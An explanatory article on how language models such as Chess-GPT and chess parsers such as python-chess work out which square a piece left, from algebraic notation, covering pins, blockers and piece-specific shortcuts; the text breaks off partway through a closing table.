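# How a language model can tell which piece moved from algebraic chess notation

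## What does an algebraic chess move leave out, and why does a model need it?

Chess players write most moves as a letter for the piece and the square it moves to. "Nf3" means that a knight has moved to f3 (the letter is N because K stands for the king). The notation leaves out the square the knight came from, which is now empty. A person at the board sees where the knight came from, and a chess program works it out from the position and the rules. A language model, a program that learns to predict how a text continues, may have only written games to learn from. It still has to work out which square is now empty, or its picture of the board will include an extra knight.

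### Two ways of writing a move

The columns of a chessboard are called files, lettered a to h from White's left. The rows are called ranks, numbered 1 to 8 from White's side. A square's name is its file letter followed by its rank number. For example, White's knights start on b1 and g1.

Standard algebraic notation (SAN) builds on these names. Readers of the internet newsgroup rec.games.chess wrote a common reference for it, the *Portable Game Notation Specification and Implementation Guide* (1994), so that chess programs could exchange games. A SAN move is a capital letter for the piece, or no letter for a pawn, followed by the destination square. Captures get an "x" before the square and checks a "+" after it. Castling, the joint move of king and rook, is written "O-O" or "O-O-O", without a square. The guide also defines Portable Game Notation (PGN), which records a game as a numbered list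 of SAN moves, usually under a header with the players' names and the event.

Chess engines mostly use a different notation, from a protocol called the Universal Chess Interface (UCI). A UCI move is the origin square followed by the destination square. *Benchmarking Prompt Optimization of Large Language Models With Chess* (2026) gives the same three opening moves as "1. e4 e5 2. Nf3" in algebraic notation and "e2e4 e7e5 g1f3" in UCI.

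| SAN | UCI | Missing from SAN | Missing from UCI |
|---|---|---|---|
| e4 | e2e4 | the piece left e2 | the piece is a pawn |
| e5 | e7e5 | the piece left e7 | the piece is a pawn |
| Nf3 | g1f3 | the piece left g1 | the piece is a knight |

SAN gives the type of the piece but not the square it left, and UCI does the reverse. An older system, long algebraic notation, recorded both ("Ng1-f3"), but rec.games.chess dismissed it as "unnecessarily bulky". The newsgroup estimated that the average SAN move is slightly longer than three characters. A UCI move takes four, or five when a pawn promotes.

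SAN sometimes includes part of the origin square. A pawn capture begins with the file the pawn came from, as in "cxb5", and when two pieces of the same type could legally move to the same square, an extra letter or digit is added to distinguish them, as in "Nbd2". Most moves include neither. In the sample game in the newsgroup's specification, Fischer against Spassky in 1992, only 10 of the 85 moves include any part of the origin (seven pawn captures and three moves like "Nbd2").

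The piece type that UCI omits is easier to recover than the origin square that SAN omits. Under UCI, the move g1f3 means that whatever stood on g1 now stands on f3. Since every game starts from the same position, one can usually identify the piece by tracing it back through earlier moves, without knowing how a knight moves. Castling is one exception, because *UCI (=universal chess interface)*, the protocol's own description, writes it as the king's move alone (e1g1) although a rook moves too. Under SAN, recovering the origin requires knowing how the piece moves and, often, what else is on the board.

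A language model can learn to track piece types from moves that don't name them, but it needs many games to do so. In *Chess as a Testbed for Language Model State Tracking*, Toshniwal, Wiseman and colleagues (2021) trained models on games in UCI notation, which doesn't name the moving piece. They then gave the models 1,000 unfinished games with the origin square of the next move and had them predict the destination. A model trained on 15,000 games lost track of the piece's type and predicted a square that the piece could not have reached on any board 168 times. Adding piece letters to a random share of the training moves, but not to the test games, cut these errors to 20. A model trained on 200,000 games without piece letters made only one.

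Researchers who study how models keep track of a game have often used UCI. Toshniwal and colleagues chose it because they wanted to ask a model about one particular piece, and SAN can leave the piece ambiguous. After 1.e4 e5 2.Nf3 Nc6 3.d4 h6, for example, the letter "B" could mean the bishop on f1 or the one on c1. *ChessQA* (Wen, Tang and Anderson, 2025), a test of chess understanding for language models, uses UCI because its text identifies a move without reference to the position. *Chess-World-Model* (Walker and Lyons, 2026), a benchmark of 10 million games in which models must output the full position after every move, also uses UCI. In all of this work the input includes the origin square, so the model never has to work out where the knight in "Nf3" came from.

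This ambiguity does arise in SAN, the notation people use. *Can Large Language Models Develop Strategic Reasoning?* (2025) reports that two general-purpose models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama3.1-8B, learned chess reasonably well with SAN and did far worse with UCI, plausibly because SAN is much more common in the text they were already trained on. That result is evidence about familiarity and doesn't show that SAN makes a game easier to follow.

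SAN also loses no information about the position if the whole game is available. *Causal Masking on Spatial Data* (2025) describes the relation as a function, since any legal PGN record, cut off after any move, leads to exactly one position. The origin of every move is therefore recoverable in principle, but a model has to work it out.

### Chess-GPT

*Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models* (Adam Karvonen, 2024) describes two small models, both called Chess-GPT, that have to do this. Both are transformers, the type of neural network behind most current language models. One has 8 layers and about 25 million parameters (adjustable numbers), and the other has 16 layers and about 50 million. Both use vectors of 512 numbers and have 8 attention heads in each layer.

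Karvonen notes in *chess llms* that the models' training text was about 16 million games from Lichess, a free chess site, not filtered by player strength. The models read PGN strings one character at a time, from a set of 32 characters, and their only task was to predict the next one. Karvonen stresses in *A Chess-GPT Linear Emergent World Representation* that they never received the board state or the rules of chess. They did get each game from its beginning, since every training batch opened with a semicolon and "1.". An input can run to 1,023 characters, enough for roughly 92 moves by each side.

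The 8-layer model plays legal moves 99.6% of the time and the 16-layer model 99.8%, while an untrained network of the same design produced no legal moves. Against the weakest setting of the engine Stockfish 16, which Karvonen puts at around 1300 Elo (the standard chess rating), the 8-layer model scored 46% and the 16-layer model 64%.

A legal-move rate of 99.8% is a little less impressive over a whole game. If errors were independent, a player making 40 moves at that rate would avoid illegal moves for the whole game about 92% of the time, and at 99.6% about 85% of the time. Still, moves this reliable deep into a game are hard to explain unless the model represents where the pieces are fairly accurately.

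### Inside a transformer

A token is the unit of text a model reads. In Chess-GPT it is one character, so "Nf3" takes up three tokens. Designers can choose other units. Chess Llama, a model by the pseudonymous developer LazyGuy-_-, has 1,974 tokens, one for each possible UCI move. When Chess-GPT reads the "f" of "Nf3", the destination is still undetermined, and the "f" could be an extra letter showing which knight moved, as in "Nfd2". The model can determine where the knight came from only after it reads the "3".

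For each token the model keeps a vector, the residual stream, which starts out representing the character and its place in the text. The model's layers then process the token in order, each reading from the residual stream, computing something and adding the result back. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the stream as a communication channel between layers, because later layers can use what an earlier one added unless something removes it.

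Every layer has an attention part and a feed-forward part. The attention part consists of heads, and these do all the carrying of information between tokens. At token *i*, a head gives each token *j* up to that point a weight $A_{ij}$, with the weights adding up to 1, and computes

$$r_i = \sum_j A_{ij} v_j$$

where $v_j$ is whatever the head extracts from the residual stream of token *j*. It then adds a transformed version of $r_i$ to the stream at token *i*. At the "3" of "Nf3", for example, a head could put nearly all its weight on the "N" two characters back and bring over the fact that the piece is a knight. Heads only look backwards, since the model has to predict each character from the ones before it.

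The feed-forward part, or MLP (multilayer perceptron), consists of neurons. Each neuron computes a weighted sum of one token's residual stream and applies a nonlinear function to it. This lets the neuron respond when several facts hold together and stay near zero when only one does. For example, a neuron might respond to the combination of "a white knight has just arrived on f3" and "there was a white knight on g1" by adding "g1 is empty" to the stream. Attention would first have to bring both facts to the same token. After the last layer, the model converts the vector into a probability for each of the 32 characters.

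None of these numbers is labelled, so researchers check whether a vector contains a fact by training a linear probe, a very simple classifier that takes the vector as input. Karvonen trained one for each of the 64 squares. The probe for g1 multiplies the 512 numbers by a 512-by-13 table of weights and converts the result into probabilities for 13 possibilities: the square is empty, or it holds one of six types of piece in one of two colours. Karvonen trained and tested the probes on games that were not in Chess-GPT's training data.

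The probes are deliberately simple. The position is not a weighted sum of the characters in a PGN string, so a probe this limited can read it accurately only if the model has already done most of the computation. Karvonen's best probes get more than 99% of squares right. Probes are well suited to testing whether the model knows which square a piece left, because after "Nf3" the probe for g1 should give "empty". But a correct reading doesn't show how the model computed the position or, by itself, that the model uses this information to choose a move.

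### What a leftover knight costs

A model that tracked where pieces arrive but not where they came from would have 35 pieces on its board after 1.e4 e5 2.Nf3, including surplus pawns on e2 and e7 and a surplus knight on g1. No later move states outright that those squares are empty, and the errors would accumulate with every move.

Now suppose the model gets the pawns right and its only mistake is leaving the knight on g1. Black replies 2...Nc6. White's knights are actually on b1 and f3, and their legal moves are Na3, Nc3, Nd4, Nxe5, Ng1, Ng5 and Nh4, so the character after "3.N" cannot be "e". But a knight on g1 could go to e2, which White's pawn has vacated, so the model will give "e" some probability.

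Training penalises the model for giving probability to a character that can't come next. For each character, the loss (the quantity that training reduces) is −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the character that actually came next. If the model gives 10% to "e" when "e" is impossible, and scales down the other characters in proportion, the loss at that point is −ln 0.9, or about 0.105, higher than if it had given "e" no probability. This holds whichever move the player made. The penalty is small, but such penalties recur across millions of games, and each one nudges the parameters towards whatever would have avoided it, without anyone having to tell the model that g1 is empty.

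The extra knight can also make legal moves look illegal. White can castle kingside only if f1 and g1 are empty. In the Fischer–Spassky game White castles on move 5, and a model that still places a knight on g1 would give "O-O" too little probability. The model could also pick the right move but write it incorrectly. If White later retreats a knight from c3 to e2, the correct text is "Ne2", but a knight on g1 could also reach e2, so the model might write "Nce2".

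A model might manage without the missing information for the first few moves, because openings repeat so often that it can memorise what usually comes next. Memorisation soon stops working. Karvonen checked a random sample of 100 games that Chess-GPT had played, and by the tenth turn none of them matched a game in the training data.

Karvonen also tested something close to planting a leftover piece. In 5,000 positions, he identified a piece the model was about to move and deleted it from the board used to judge legality. He left the game text unchanged, so the unaltered model still had a piece that the board lacked. Only 40.5% of the 16-layer model's moves and 41.0% of the 8-layer model's were legal on the reduced board. The illegal moves typically came from the model still moving the deleted piece. When he also subtracted the piece from the residual stream, using the direction the probe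 had found, the figures rose to 92.0% and 90.4%, which shows that the model's internal board affects its moves.

The 41% is close to a worst case, though, because he chose pieces the model was already about to move. If the model lost track of a knight on g1 that no sensible player would move, it might still play twenty moves without an illegal one. So even a legal-move rate of 99.8% doesn't measure how often Chess-GPT gets the origin square right.

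## How does a chess program work out the origin square?

Like Chess-GPT, software that reads chess games isn't given the knight's origin square in "Nf3". Its advantage is that it keeps an exact board state (which piece, if any, stands on each of the 64 squares) and has the rules of chess programmed into it. It can therefore work out the origin square with a short calculation, without guessing.

A chess program's parser converts written moves into moves on a board. The Python chess library python-chess has a SAN parser called parse_san, and Fiekas publishes all of its code in *Source code for chess*.

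### The five steps

The parser reads the piece type and the destination from the text, along with any disambiguator (the extra letter or digit in a move like "Nbd2"). Then it looks for the piece that moved. Without the programming details, the search goes like this:

1. List the pieces of the named type and colour. These are the candidates.
2. Keep the candidates that could reach the destination in one move on an empty board.
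3. Drop any candidate with a blocker, which is a piece standing between it and the destination.
4. Drop any candidate that doesn't match the disambiguator, if there is one.
5. Drop any candidate whose move would leave its own king under attack.

For 2.Nf3, after 1.e4 e5, the candidates are the white knights on b1 and g1. Only g1 is a knight's move from f3, so step 2 rules out b1 and the later steps have nothing to remove.

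The steps give the same answer in any order, because each one only removes candidates and none depends on what another has removed. python-chess applies the disambiguator first and the piece type second, then handles movement, blockers and the king together when it generates legal moves. It stores a set of squares as a 64-bit number with one bit for each square. One number marks the knights of both colours and another marks all of White's pieces, so the bits set in both are White's knights. The program turns a file letter into a number with eight bits set and combines it with the others in the same way.

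The parser doesn't need to search for the origin squares when the move is castling. "O-O" can only mean the king and the rook on the h-file side, both on their starting squares, so it just checks that castling is legal.

### The procedure as a set

The five steps amount to a definition. Let *B* be the board state just before the move, *c* the colour of the player whose turn it is, and *m* the written move. The text of *m* gives a piece type *T*, a destination *d* and a set *F* of squares that the disambiguator allows. *F* is all 64 squares if there is no disambiguator, eight squares if it is a file letter or a rank digit, and one square if it is both. The possible origin squares are then

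$$O(B,m)=\{\,s\in F:\ B(s)=(c,T),\ \ d\in R_T(s),\ \ \mathrm{between}(s,d)\cap\mathrm{occ}(B)=\varnothing,\ \ \mathrm{safe}_c(B_{s\to d})\,\}$$

where

- $B(s)=(c,T)$ means that a piece of colour *c* and type *T* stands on *s*;
- $R_T(s)$ is the set of squares that such a piece could reach from *s* on an empty board (for a pawn, the squares straight ahead, or the diagonal ones if the move is a capture);
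- $\mathrm{between}(s,d)$ is the set of squares strictly between *s* and *d* on a shared rank, file or diagonal, which is empty for a knight's move;
- $\mathrm{occ}(B)$ is the set of occupied squares;
- $B_{s\to d}$ is the board after the piece has moved from *s* to *d* and any captured piece has gone;
- $\mathrm{safe}_c$ means that no opposing piece attacks the king of colour *c*.

For 2.Nf3 this gives $O(B,m)=\{g1\}$. The definition leaves out one rule of chess, that a piece can't land on a square occupied by its own side. That rule depends only on the destination, which is the same for every candidate, so it can't distinguish between them.

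If the move is legal and correctly written, the set of possible origin squares has exactly one member. It has at least one because the true origin passes every test: the right kind of piece stood there, that piece could make the move, and any disambiguator matches the square.

At most one origin square fits the move because whoever wrote it has already ruled out the others. When python-chess writes a move, it checks whether other pieces of the same type could legally go to the same square. If none could, the true origin is the only candidate even without a disambiguator. If some could, python-chess adds the file, the rank or both, whichever is enough to exclude them. With pawns, the reason is different. A pawn can't jump over another pawn, so at most one pawn on a file can advance to a given square. A pawn capture always includes the file, and a pawn could make the capture from only one square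 on that file.

This argument assumes that the writer and the reader have the same board and apply the same rules. python-chess reports an error if the set is empty ("illegal san") or has several members ("ambiguous san"). shakmaty, a chess library for the programming language Rust, has the same two errors. It also requires the "x" of a capture to match the board, whereas python-chess would accept "Nxf3" for a knight moving to an empty f3.

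### A blocked rook

Blockers matter in the following opening:

1.e4 e5 2.Nf3 Nc6 3.Bc4 Bc5 4.O-O Nf6 5.Qe2 d6 6.Rd1

White has rooks on a1 and f1 (the second got there by castling). Both are on the same rank as d1, so either could make the move if no other pieces were in the way.

| Candidate | Squares between it and d1 | Pieces on those squares | Can it reach d1? |
|---|---|---|---|
| a1 | b1, c1 | knight, bishop | no |
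| f1 | e1 | none | yes |

The f1 rook moved, and a1 still has its rook.

To find where a rook can go, python-chess in effect starts at the rook's square and steps outwards in each direction until it reaches a piece or the edge of the board. From a1 it reaches the knight on b1 immediately. From f1 it passes e1 and d1 before it reaches the bishop on c1. The program works out these results in advance for every square and every arrangement of pieces along the rook's lines, and looks them up during a game.

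A single piece between the a1 rook and d1 is enough to rule that rook out. If White had played 6.Nc3 first, the bishop on c1 would still block the a1 rook, and "Rd1" would still mean the rook from f1. The notation changes only once both the knight and the bishop have moved. Suppose the game goes 6.d3 O-O 7.Be3 Bb6 8.Nc3 Bg4 instead. Now b1, c1, d1 and e1 are empty and either rook can go to d1, so White has to write 9.Rad1 or 9.Rfd1. In "Rad1" the "a" limits *F* to the a-file, which excludes the f1 rook.

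In the same example, one mistake about an origin can cause another. A reader who puts White's bishop on e3 after 7.Be3 but forgets to remove it from c1 will find no rook able to play 9.Rad1, because the leftover bishop blocks the a1 rook and the letter "a" excludes the f1 rook. A reader who makes the opposite mistake, and has wrongly removed both the b1 knight and the c1 bishop, will find two rooks able to play 6.Rd1. A parser stops with an error in such cases, but a language model gets no such signal and has to predict the next character from whatever board it has.

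### A pinned knight

Sometimes two candidates can both reach the destination, and the notation still adds nothing to distinguish them. This happens after:

1.d4 Nf6 2.c4 e6 3.Nc3 Bb4 4.e3 O-O 5.Ne2

White's knights are on c3 and g1, and e2 is a knight's move from both. Knights jump, so no piece can block them, and the notation has no disambiguator. Both knights are therefore still candidates after the first four steps.

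The position of White's king determines which knight can move to e2. The king is on e1, on the same diagonal as Black's bishop on b4. Of the two squares between them, d2 is empty and c3 holds a knight. That knight is pinned, which means it can't legally move because the bishop would then attack the king. The knight that moved to e2 therefore came from g1.

The newsgroup's PGN specification, *PGN-Standard.txt*, uses this same arrangement of pieces to explain why the move is written "Ne2", and notes that without the bishop on b4, White would have to write "Nce2" or "Nge2". That could easily happen in a real game. If Black plays 3...d5 and 4...Be7 while White makes the same four moves, the same knight move is written 5.Nge2 because Black's bishop is on e7 instead of b4.

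python-chess accepts more detail than necessary, so it still parses "Nge2" correctly if the writer overlooked the pin and added the "g". But a reader who overlooks the pin will see two possible meanings for "Ne2". If they choose the wrong one, they will think White's knights are on e2 and g1, when they are really on c3 and e2.

Under the Laws of Chess published by FIDE (2022), the international chess federation, a pinned piece still attacks the squares it can't legally move to. The c3 knight therefore attacks e2 even though it can't go there, and only legal moves count in SAN. The same law simplifies step 5. When the parser checks whether a black piece attacks White's king, it can ignore whether that piece is pinned, so it never has to work out Black's legal replies.

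### Pinned pieces that can still move

A pinned rook, bishop or queen can sometimes move along the line of the pin and still shield the king, so step 5 can't be replaced with a rule that drops every pinned piece. That simpler rule does work for knights, because a knight's move always takes it off the line.

In *Parsing PGN files*, Mensch-Maschine describes this problem in a game downloaded from the internet. Two rooks could reach g8, but both were pinned, so the program discarded them and had no candidate left. But one rook was pinned along the back rank, which includes g8, so it could legally move there.

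In one such position, Black has a king on h8 and rooks on f8 and g7. A white queen on a8 pins the f8 rook along the rank, and a white bishop on e5 pins the g7 rook along the diagonal. The other squares on those two lines are empty. Black plays "Rg8". The g7 rook cannot have made that move, because it would have exposed the king to the bishop. The origin must be f8, since a rook moving from there to g8 still blocks the queen and leaves the g7 rook blocking the bishop.

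What the parser has to test is whether the king is safe after the move, as step 5 has it. The most direct way is to make the move on a copy of the board and see whether anything attacks the king. python-chess usually avoids this with an equivalent test. From the king's square, it finds each opposing rook, bishop or queen that would attack the king if nothing were in the way. If exactly one piece stands in between, and it belongs to the king's side, that piece is pinned. (With two pieces in between, either can leave and the other still shields the king.) Write *P* for the set of squares holding pinned pieces and *k* for the king's square. When the king is not already in check, a move from *s* to *d* by another piece is safe if

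$$s\notin P\quad\text{or}\quad k\in\mathrm{line}(s,d)$$

where $\mathrm{line}(s,d)$ is the whole rank, file or diagonal through both squares, and is empty if they don't share one. In the example, the line through f8 and g8 is the eighth rank, which includes the king on h8, so the move is safe. The line through g7 and g8 is the g-file, which doesn't. For the knight in the earlier game, c3 and e2 share no line at all, so the move fails.

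En passant captures, in which a pawn takes an opposing pawn that has just advanced two squares to land beside it, are an exception. Two pawns leave the same rank at once, which can expose the king even if neither pawn was pinned on its own, so python-chess checks for this separately. These captures never make the origin ambiguous, because the notation includes the capturing pawn's file.

### Being in check does not choose between candidates

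A check does not by itself narrow down the candidates, even though it makes most of the checked side's moves illegal.

After 1.d4 Nf6 2.c4 e6 3.Nf3 Bb4+, nothing stands on c3 this time, so the bishop checks White's king along the diagonal. The knights on b1 and f3 can both block the check on d2, so "Nd2" would be ambiguous, and White has to write 4.Nbd2 or 4.Nfd2.

This is true of checks generally. If one piece is giving check, any reply by a piece other than the king must either capture it or land between it and the king. Whether a move does so depends on its destination, which all the candidates share. When there is a single checking piece, python-chess considers non-king moves only to that piece's square and the squares in between. En passant is again an exception, because the captured pawn isn't on the destination square. If two pieces give check at once, only the king can move, so there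 is only one candidate.

When the king is in check, a pin may exclude a candidate. Suppose c1 and d1 were empty in this position and a black rook stood on a1. The rook would pin the b1 knight to White's king along the first rank, so only the f3 knight could go to d2, and "Nd2" would be correct. Testing whether the king is safe after the move covers both checks and pins, so a parser needs no separate rule for check.

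Both python-chess and shakmaty ignore the "+" at the end of a checking move when they look for the origin square. A reader could occasionally use the sign to tell two candidates apart, when only one of them would give check by uncovering an attack from a piece behind it. The PGN specification requires the extra letter even then.

### When a parser can skip the king test

Testing king safety takes time and is often unnecessary. Pagé asked other chess programmers, in *Check move validity for a pinned pieces*, how to find the squares a pinned piece can still reach. One replied that he makes the move and sees whether the king is attacked. H. G. Muller, who had written a position search for the chess program WinBoard, suggested ignoring legality at first and testing it only if more than one candidate was left. He reported that this made reading large PGN files enormously faster.

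Muller's method is safe as long as the game contains only legal moves. The true origin passes every test, so if only one candidate is left at any stage, it must be the right one. One candidate is left for 2.Nf3 after step 2 and for 6.Rd1 after step 3, so the program doesn't need to check the king's position for either move. For 5.Ne2, two knights are left after step 4, so it does. The drawback is that the program won't notice an illegal move that has only one candidate. Muller thought this was acceptable because the user would find out when loading the game.

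A reader of legal games who never considered the king would therefore make mistakes only when two or more pieces of the same type can reach the destination, the notation doesn't distinguish them, and only one can move there without leaving its own king in check. Ignoring blockers would likewise cause mistakes only when the notation fits more than one piece. If White has only one rook left, "Rd1" identifies it even if the reader ignores the squares in between.

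## How much of the board does each kind of piece require?

A reader can usually find the origin square with much less work than the full procedure takes. For some moves, the notation alone is enough, and for many others, the reader only needs to know where one piece now stands. These shortcuts follow from the rules of chess, but a trained model may or may not use them.

A short game is useful for checking them. The FIDE laws print a sample game of 21 moves both with and without origin squares. It opens with 1.e4 e5 2.Nf3 Nf6 3.d4 exd4 4.e5 Ne4. White's queen then takes the pawn on d4, and the game continues:

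5.Qxd4 d5 6.exd6 Nxd6 7.Bg5 Nc6 8.Qe3+ Be7 9.Nbd2 O-O 10.O-O-O Re8 11.Kb1

(The version with origin squares has a misprint at move 8, where the queen goes to d3 instead of e3. The origins are all correct.)

It also helps to know how common each kind of move is. In *rarest-move-in-chess*, the YouTuber paralogical counted 342 billion moves in 5.2 billion rated games played on Lichess between July 2014 and December 2023. Chess-GPT's training games also came from Lichess.

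### Castling and pawn moves

Castling is the easiest case because the king and rook must still be on their starting squares. White's "O-O" takes the king from e1 to g1 and the rook from h1 to f1, and "O-O-O" takes the king from e1 to c1 and the rook from a1 to d1. Black's pieces do the same on the eighth rank. The reader only needs to know whose turn it is, and in a PGN string White's moves come right after the move number.

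Pawn captures are nearly as easy. The notation gives the file the pawn came from, and pawns capture one square diagonally forward, so the pawn started one rank behind its destination. White's "exd5" starts on e4. In the sample game, Black's 3...exd4 starts on e5, because Black's pawns move down the board.

An en passant capture empties two squares, and the text names neither of them in full. White's 6.exd6 starts on e5, like any other pawn capture on d6 from the e-file, but the captured pawn is on d5. *PGN-Standard* has no special notation for en passant, so the move is written just as it would be if the captured pawn had been on d6. FIDE lets players add "e.p." but doesn't require it.

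The previous move is enough to recognise en passant. If Black has just played 5...d5, d6 is empty whether the pawn came from d7 or d6, so a white pawn can capture there only en passant. In general, if a pawn captures on the square directly behind an enemy pawn that has just advanced, the capture is en passant and removes that enemy pawn. Since en passant is legal only on the very next move, this test identifies every case.

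En passant is the only capture in which the capturing piece doesn't land on the captured piece's square. A reader who misses an en passant capture will have an extra pawn on the board.

Pawn moves that aren't captures are called pushes. A push stays on one file, so the destination gives the file of the origin. Fiekas's parser uses this to narrow the search when a pawn move has no file letter. The origin is one rank back unless the pawn has advanced two squares. A white pawn arriving on e4 could have come from e3 or e2, and the reader only has to check whether a pawn stands on e3. If one does, it made the move, because it would have blocked a pawn on e2. If not, the pawn came from e2.

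To tell whether a white pawn advanced to e4 from e2 or e3, the reader only needs to know whether e3 was occupied. If it was, the piece there must have been the white pawn that moved, since any other piece on e3 would have left no white pawn able to advance legally to e4. The question comes up only when a white pawn advances to the fourth rank or a black pawn to the fifth. In the sample game, for example, the pawn White moved with 4.e5 can only have come from e4.

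A promoting pawn's origin is as easy to find as any other pawn's. "e8=Q" starts on e7 and "dxe8=Q" on d7. But promotion puts a new piece on the board, which can stop the shortcuts for other pieces from working.

### Kings and queens

Each side always has one king, because it can't be captured and no pawn can become one. To find where a king move starts, the reader only needs to know where that king last arrived, not how kings move. The king may have arrived by castling. White's 11.Kb1 starts on c1 because 10.O-O-O put the king there, and a reader who looked only for earlier moves beginning with "K" would wrongly choose e1.

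The same shortcut works for a queen as long as its side has only one. In the sample game, 5.Qxd4 starts on d1 and 8.Qe3+ starts on d4. The reader can ignore everything else on the board, even though a queen can move in eight directions and other pieces can block it. A mistake about one queen move doesn't affect the next, because the text always gives the square where the queen landed.

A player who loses the queen and later promotes a pawn to a new one again has only one queen, so the shortcut still works if the reader counts the promotion as an arrival. It fails when a player has two queens at once. The reader then has to check ranks, files and diagonals for blockers, and sometimes for pins.

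Having a second queen is fairly uncommon. paralogical counted 886 million promotions to a queen, so at most 17% of the games had such a promotion, and in some of those the original queen had already been captured. The count doesn't show how often players moved a queen while they had two. Only 0.44% of queen moves had a disambiguator, but that figure leaves out moves that only one of the two queens could make.

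### Bishops and square colour

A player normally has two bishops, one on each colour, and they can never reach the same square. If the files are numbered from 1 to 8, the sum of a square's file and rank numbers is even on dark squares (a1 gives 2) and odd on light squares (h1 gives 9). A bishop that moves *k* squares changes both its file and its rank by *k*, so the sum changes by 2*k*, −2*k* or 0, which is always even. The bishop therefore stays on one colour for the whole game.

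White's bishops start on c1, which is dark, and f1, which is light, so the colour of the destination square shows which one moved. For example, g5 is dark (7 + 5 = 12), so in 7.Bg5 the bishop from c1 moved. In 8...Be7, Black's bishop also lands on a dark square, so it is the one that started on f8.

The reader then needs that bishop's present square, which is the last square of the same colour that one of the player's bishops moved to, or its starting square if it hasn't moved. Blockers and pins don't matter, because there is only one candidate. It also doesn't matter if the reader forgets that the opponent has captured a bishop, since no later move will refer to it.

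This rule can fail only if a pawn has promoted to a bishop on the same colour as another bishop of its side. Players almost always choose a queen instead. At most one Lichess game in 2,000 had a promotion to a bishop, and about four bishop moves in a million had a disambiguator. Mensch-Maschine found a single example in a file of more than a million games.

### Knights and the parity rule

A knight, by contrast, always moves to a square of the opposite color. It changes its file by one and its rank by two, or the reverse, so the sum of its file and rank goes up or down by an odd number, either 1 or 3. Elkies and Stanley use this fact in *The Mathematical Knight* to solve an endgame that Black could win if the knight could return to its square in an odd number of moves. This is impossible because an odd number of moves always leaves the knight on the opposite color.

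A knight that moves must have come from a square of the opposite colour to its destination. This identifies the knight if the player's two knights were on different colours, but not if they were on the same colour.

Whether they are on different colours depends only on how many moves they have made. White's knights start on b1 (light) and g1 (dark), and Black's on b8 (dark) and g8 (light). Each knight move changes the colour under one of the two knights. Write $c(s)$ for the sum of the file and rank of square *s*, and let $s_1$ and $s_2$ be the knights' present squares and *n* the total number of moves the two have made. Then

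$$c(s_1)+c(s_2)\equiv 1+n \pmod 2$$

When *n* is even, one sum is odd and the other even, so the knights are on different colours. When *n* is odd, they are on the same colour.

As long as both original knights are on the board and no pawn has become a knight, the destination's colour therefore shows which square the knight came from on a player's first, third and fifth knight moves, and so on, counting both knights together. The reader still has to know where both knights stand, but not which squares a knight can reach.

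Even on a player's second knight move, the destination square may not show which knight moved. Suppose White plays 1.Nf3, later moves the d-pawn, and then moves a knight to d2. The knights on b1 and f3 are both on light squares and d2 is dark, so colour rules out neither. Both can also reach d2, so the move has to be written with an extra letter, as Nbd2 or Nfd2.

The sample game has six knight moves, and the rule can be checked on each:

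| Move | Earlier knight moves by that side | Where the knights stand | Destination | What settles the origin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.Nf3 | 0 | b1 (light), g1 (dark) | light | colour: g1 |
| 2...Nf6 | 0 | b8 (dark), g8 (light) | dark | colour: g8 |
| 4...Ne4 | 1 | b8 (dark), f6 (dark) | light | only f6 is a knight's move away |
| 6...Nxd6 | 2 | b8 (dark), e4 (light) | dark | colour: e4 |
| 7...Nc6 | 3 | b8 (dark), d6 (dark) | light | only b8 is a knight's move away |
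| 9.Nbd2 | 1 | b1 (light), f3 (light) | dark | the letter "b" |

The origins agree with those that FIDE prints.

After a side's knights have made an odd number of moves in total, the reader has to work out which knight can reach the destination. If both can, the notation includes a disambiguator unless one of them is pinned. On Lichess, 5.7% of knight moves have a disambiguator. In the "Ne2" example with knights on c3 and g1, White's knights had made one move, so both were on dark squares and only the pin determined which could move to e2. As long as the parity rule applies, a pin can't be what determines which knight moved after an even number of moves, because only one knight can reach the destination.

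When a player has only one knight left, its present square is enough. But the reader has to notice the capture. On a board this happens automatically, because the capturing piece takes over the square. A reader who instead keeps a list of knights and the squares they last reached could go wrong here:

1.e4 e5 2.Nf3 Nc6 3.Bb5 a6 4.Bxc6 dxc6 5.O-O Ne7

Black's only knight is on g8, so 5...Ne7 starts there. If the list still has a knight on c6, either knight could reach e7, and the text has no letter to show which one moved.

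Forgetting the capture does no harm after an even number of knight moves, because the captured knight's square and the surviving knight's square then have different colours. A knight always moves to a square of the opposite colour, so the captured knight could not have reached the survivor's destination.

A promotion to a knight can break the link between colour and the number of moves. The knight that moved still came from a square of the opposite colour, so a reader who tracks the actual squares can keep using that test. These promotions occurred in at most one Lichess game in 900.

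### Rooks

A rook can move to a square of either colour, so the destination's colour doesn't help identify the square it came from. On an empty board, a rook can reach any given square from 14 others, compared with at most eight for a knight. A player's two rooks can therefore often reach the same square. On Lichess, 15.3% of rook moves had a disambiguator, the highest share for any piece.

Some of the remaining moves are easy. If only one rook shares a rank or file with the destination, that rook moved. If both rooks are on the same line and on the same side of the destination, the nearer one moved, because it blocks the other. For example, with rooks on a1 and c1, "Rd1" must mean that the rook on c1 moved.

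Otherwise the reader has to know which squares are empty. In the sample game, Black plays 10...Re8 with rooks on a8 and f8. Both are on the same rank as e8, but the bishop on c8 and the queen on d8 block the a8 rook, so the f8 rook moved. The reader also has to know that there is a rook on f8. It got there when Black castled, and the notation for castling doesn't contain an "R".

The blockers here are Black's own pieces, as in the earlier "Rd1" example, but an opponent's piece has the same effect. Suppose White has rooks on a1 and d5, the squares b1, c1, d2 and d4 are empty, and a black knight stands on d3. "Rd1" can then only mean the a1 rook. If d3 were also empty, both rooks could go to d1, and White would have to write "Rad1" or "Rdd1".

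Finding a rook's origin can therefore depend on the positions of every other kind of piece, including the opponent's, and an earlier mistake about any of them can lead to a wrong answer. After 6.exd6 in the sample game, a reader who forgot to remove Black's pawn from d5 would wrongly think it still blocked the d-file, where White's rook arrives four moves later. Kings, lone queens and ordinary bishops don't have this problem, because finding their origins doesn't require knowing which pieces stand between squares.

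If both rooks have a clear path and the notation has no disambiguator, the reader also has to check for pins. After the opponent captures one of the rooks, the reader only needs to know which rook is gone and where the other one is. A promotion to a rook can bring back the difficulty, but this happened in at most one Lichess game in 400.

### What each move requires

Castling and the moves of pawns, kings, queens and bishops made up 69% of the Lichess moves. The reader can find the origin of all of these without checking for blockers or pins, except for some moves by players with a second queen and a tiny number by players with an extra bishop. Rook moves, which most often require checking for blockers, made up 14%.

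| Move | What the reader needs besides the text and whose turn it is | When this changes | Share of Lichess moves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Castling | nothing | never | 2.3% |
| Pawn capture | nothing for the origin; the previous move, to recognise en passant | never | 6.3% |
| Pawn push | whether the square behind is occupied, if a two-square advance could reach the destination | never | 21.6% |
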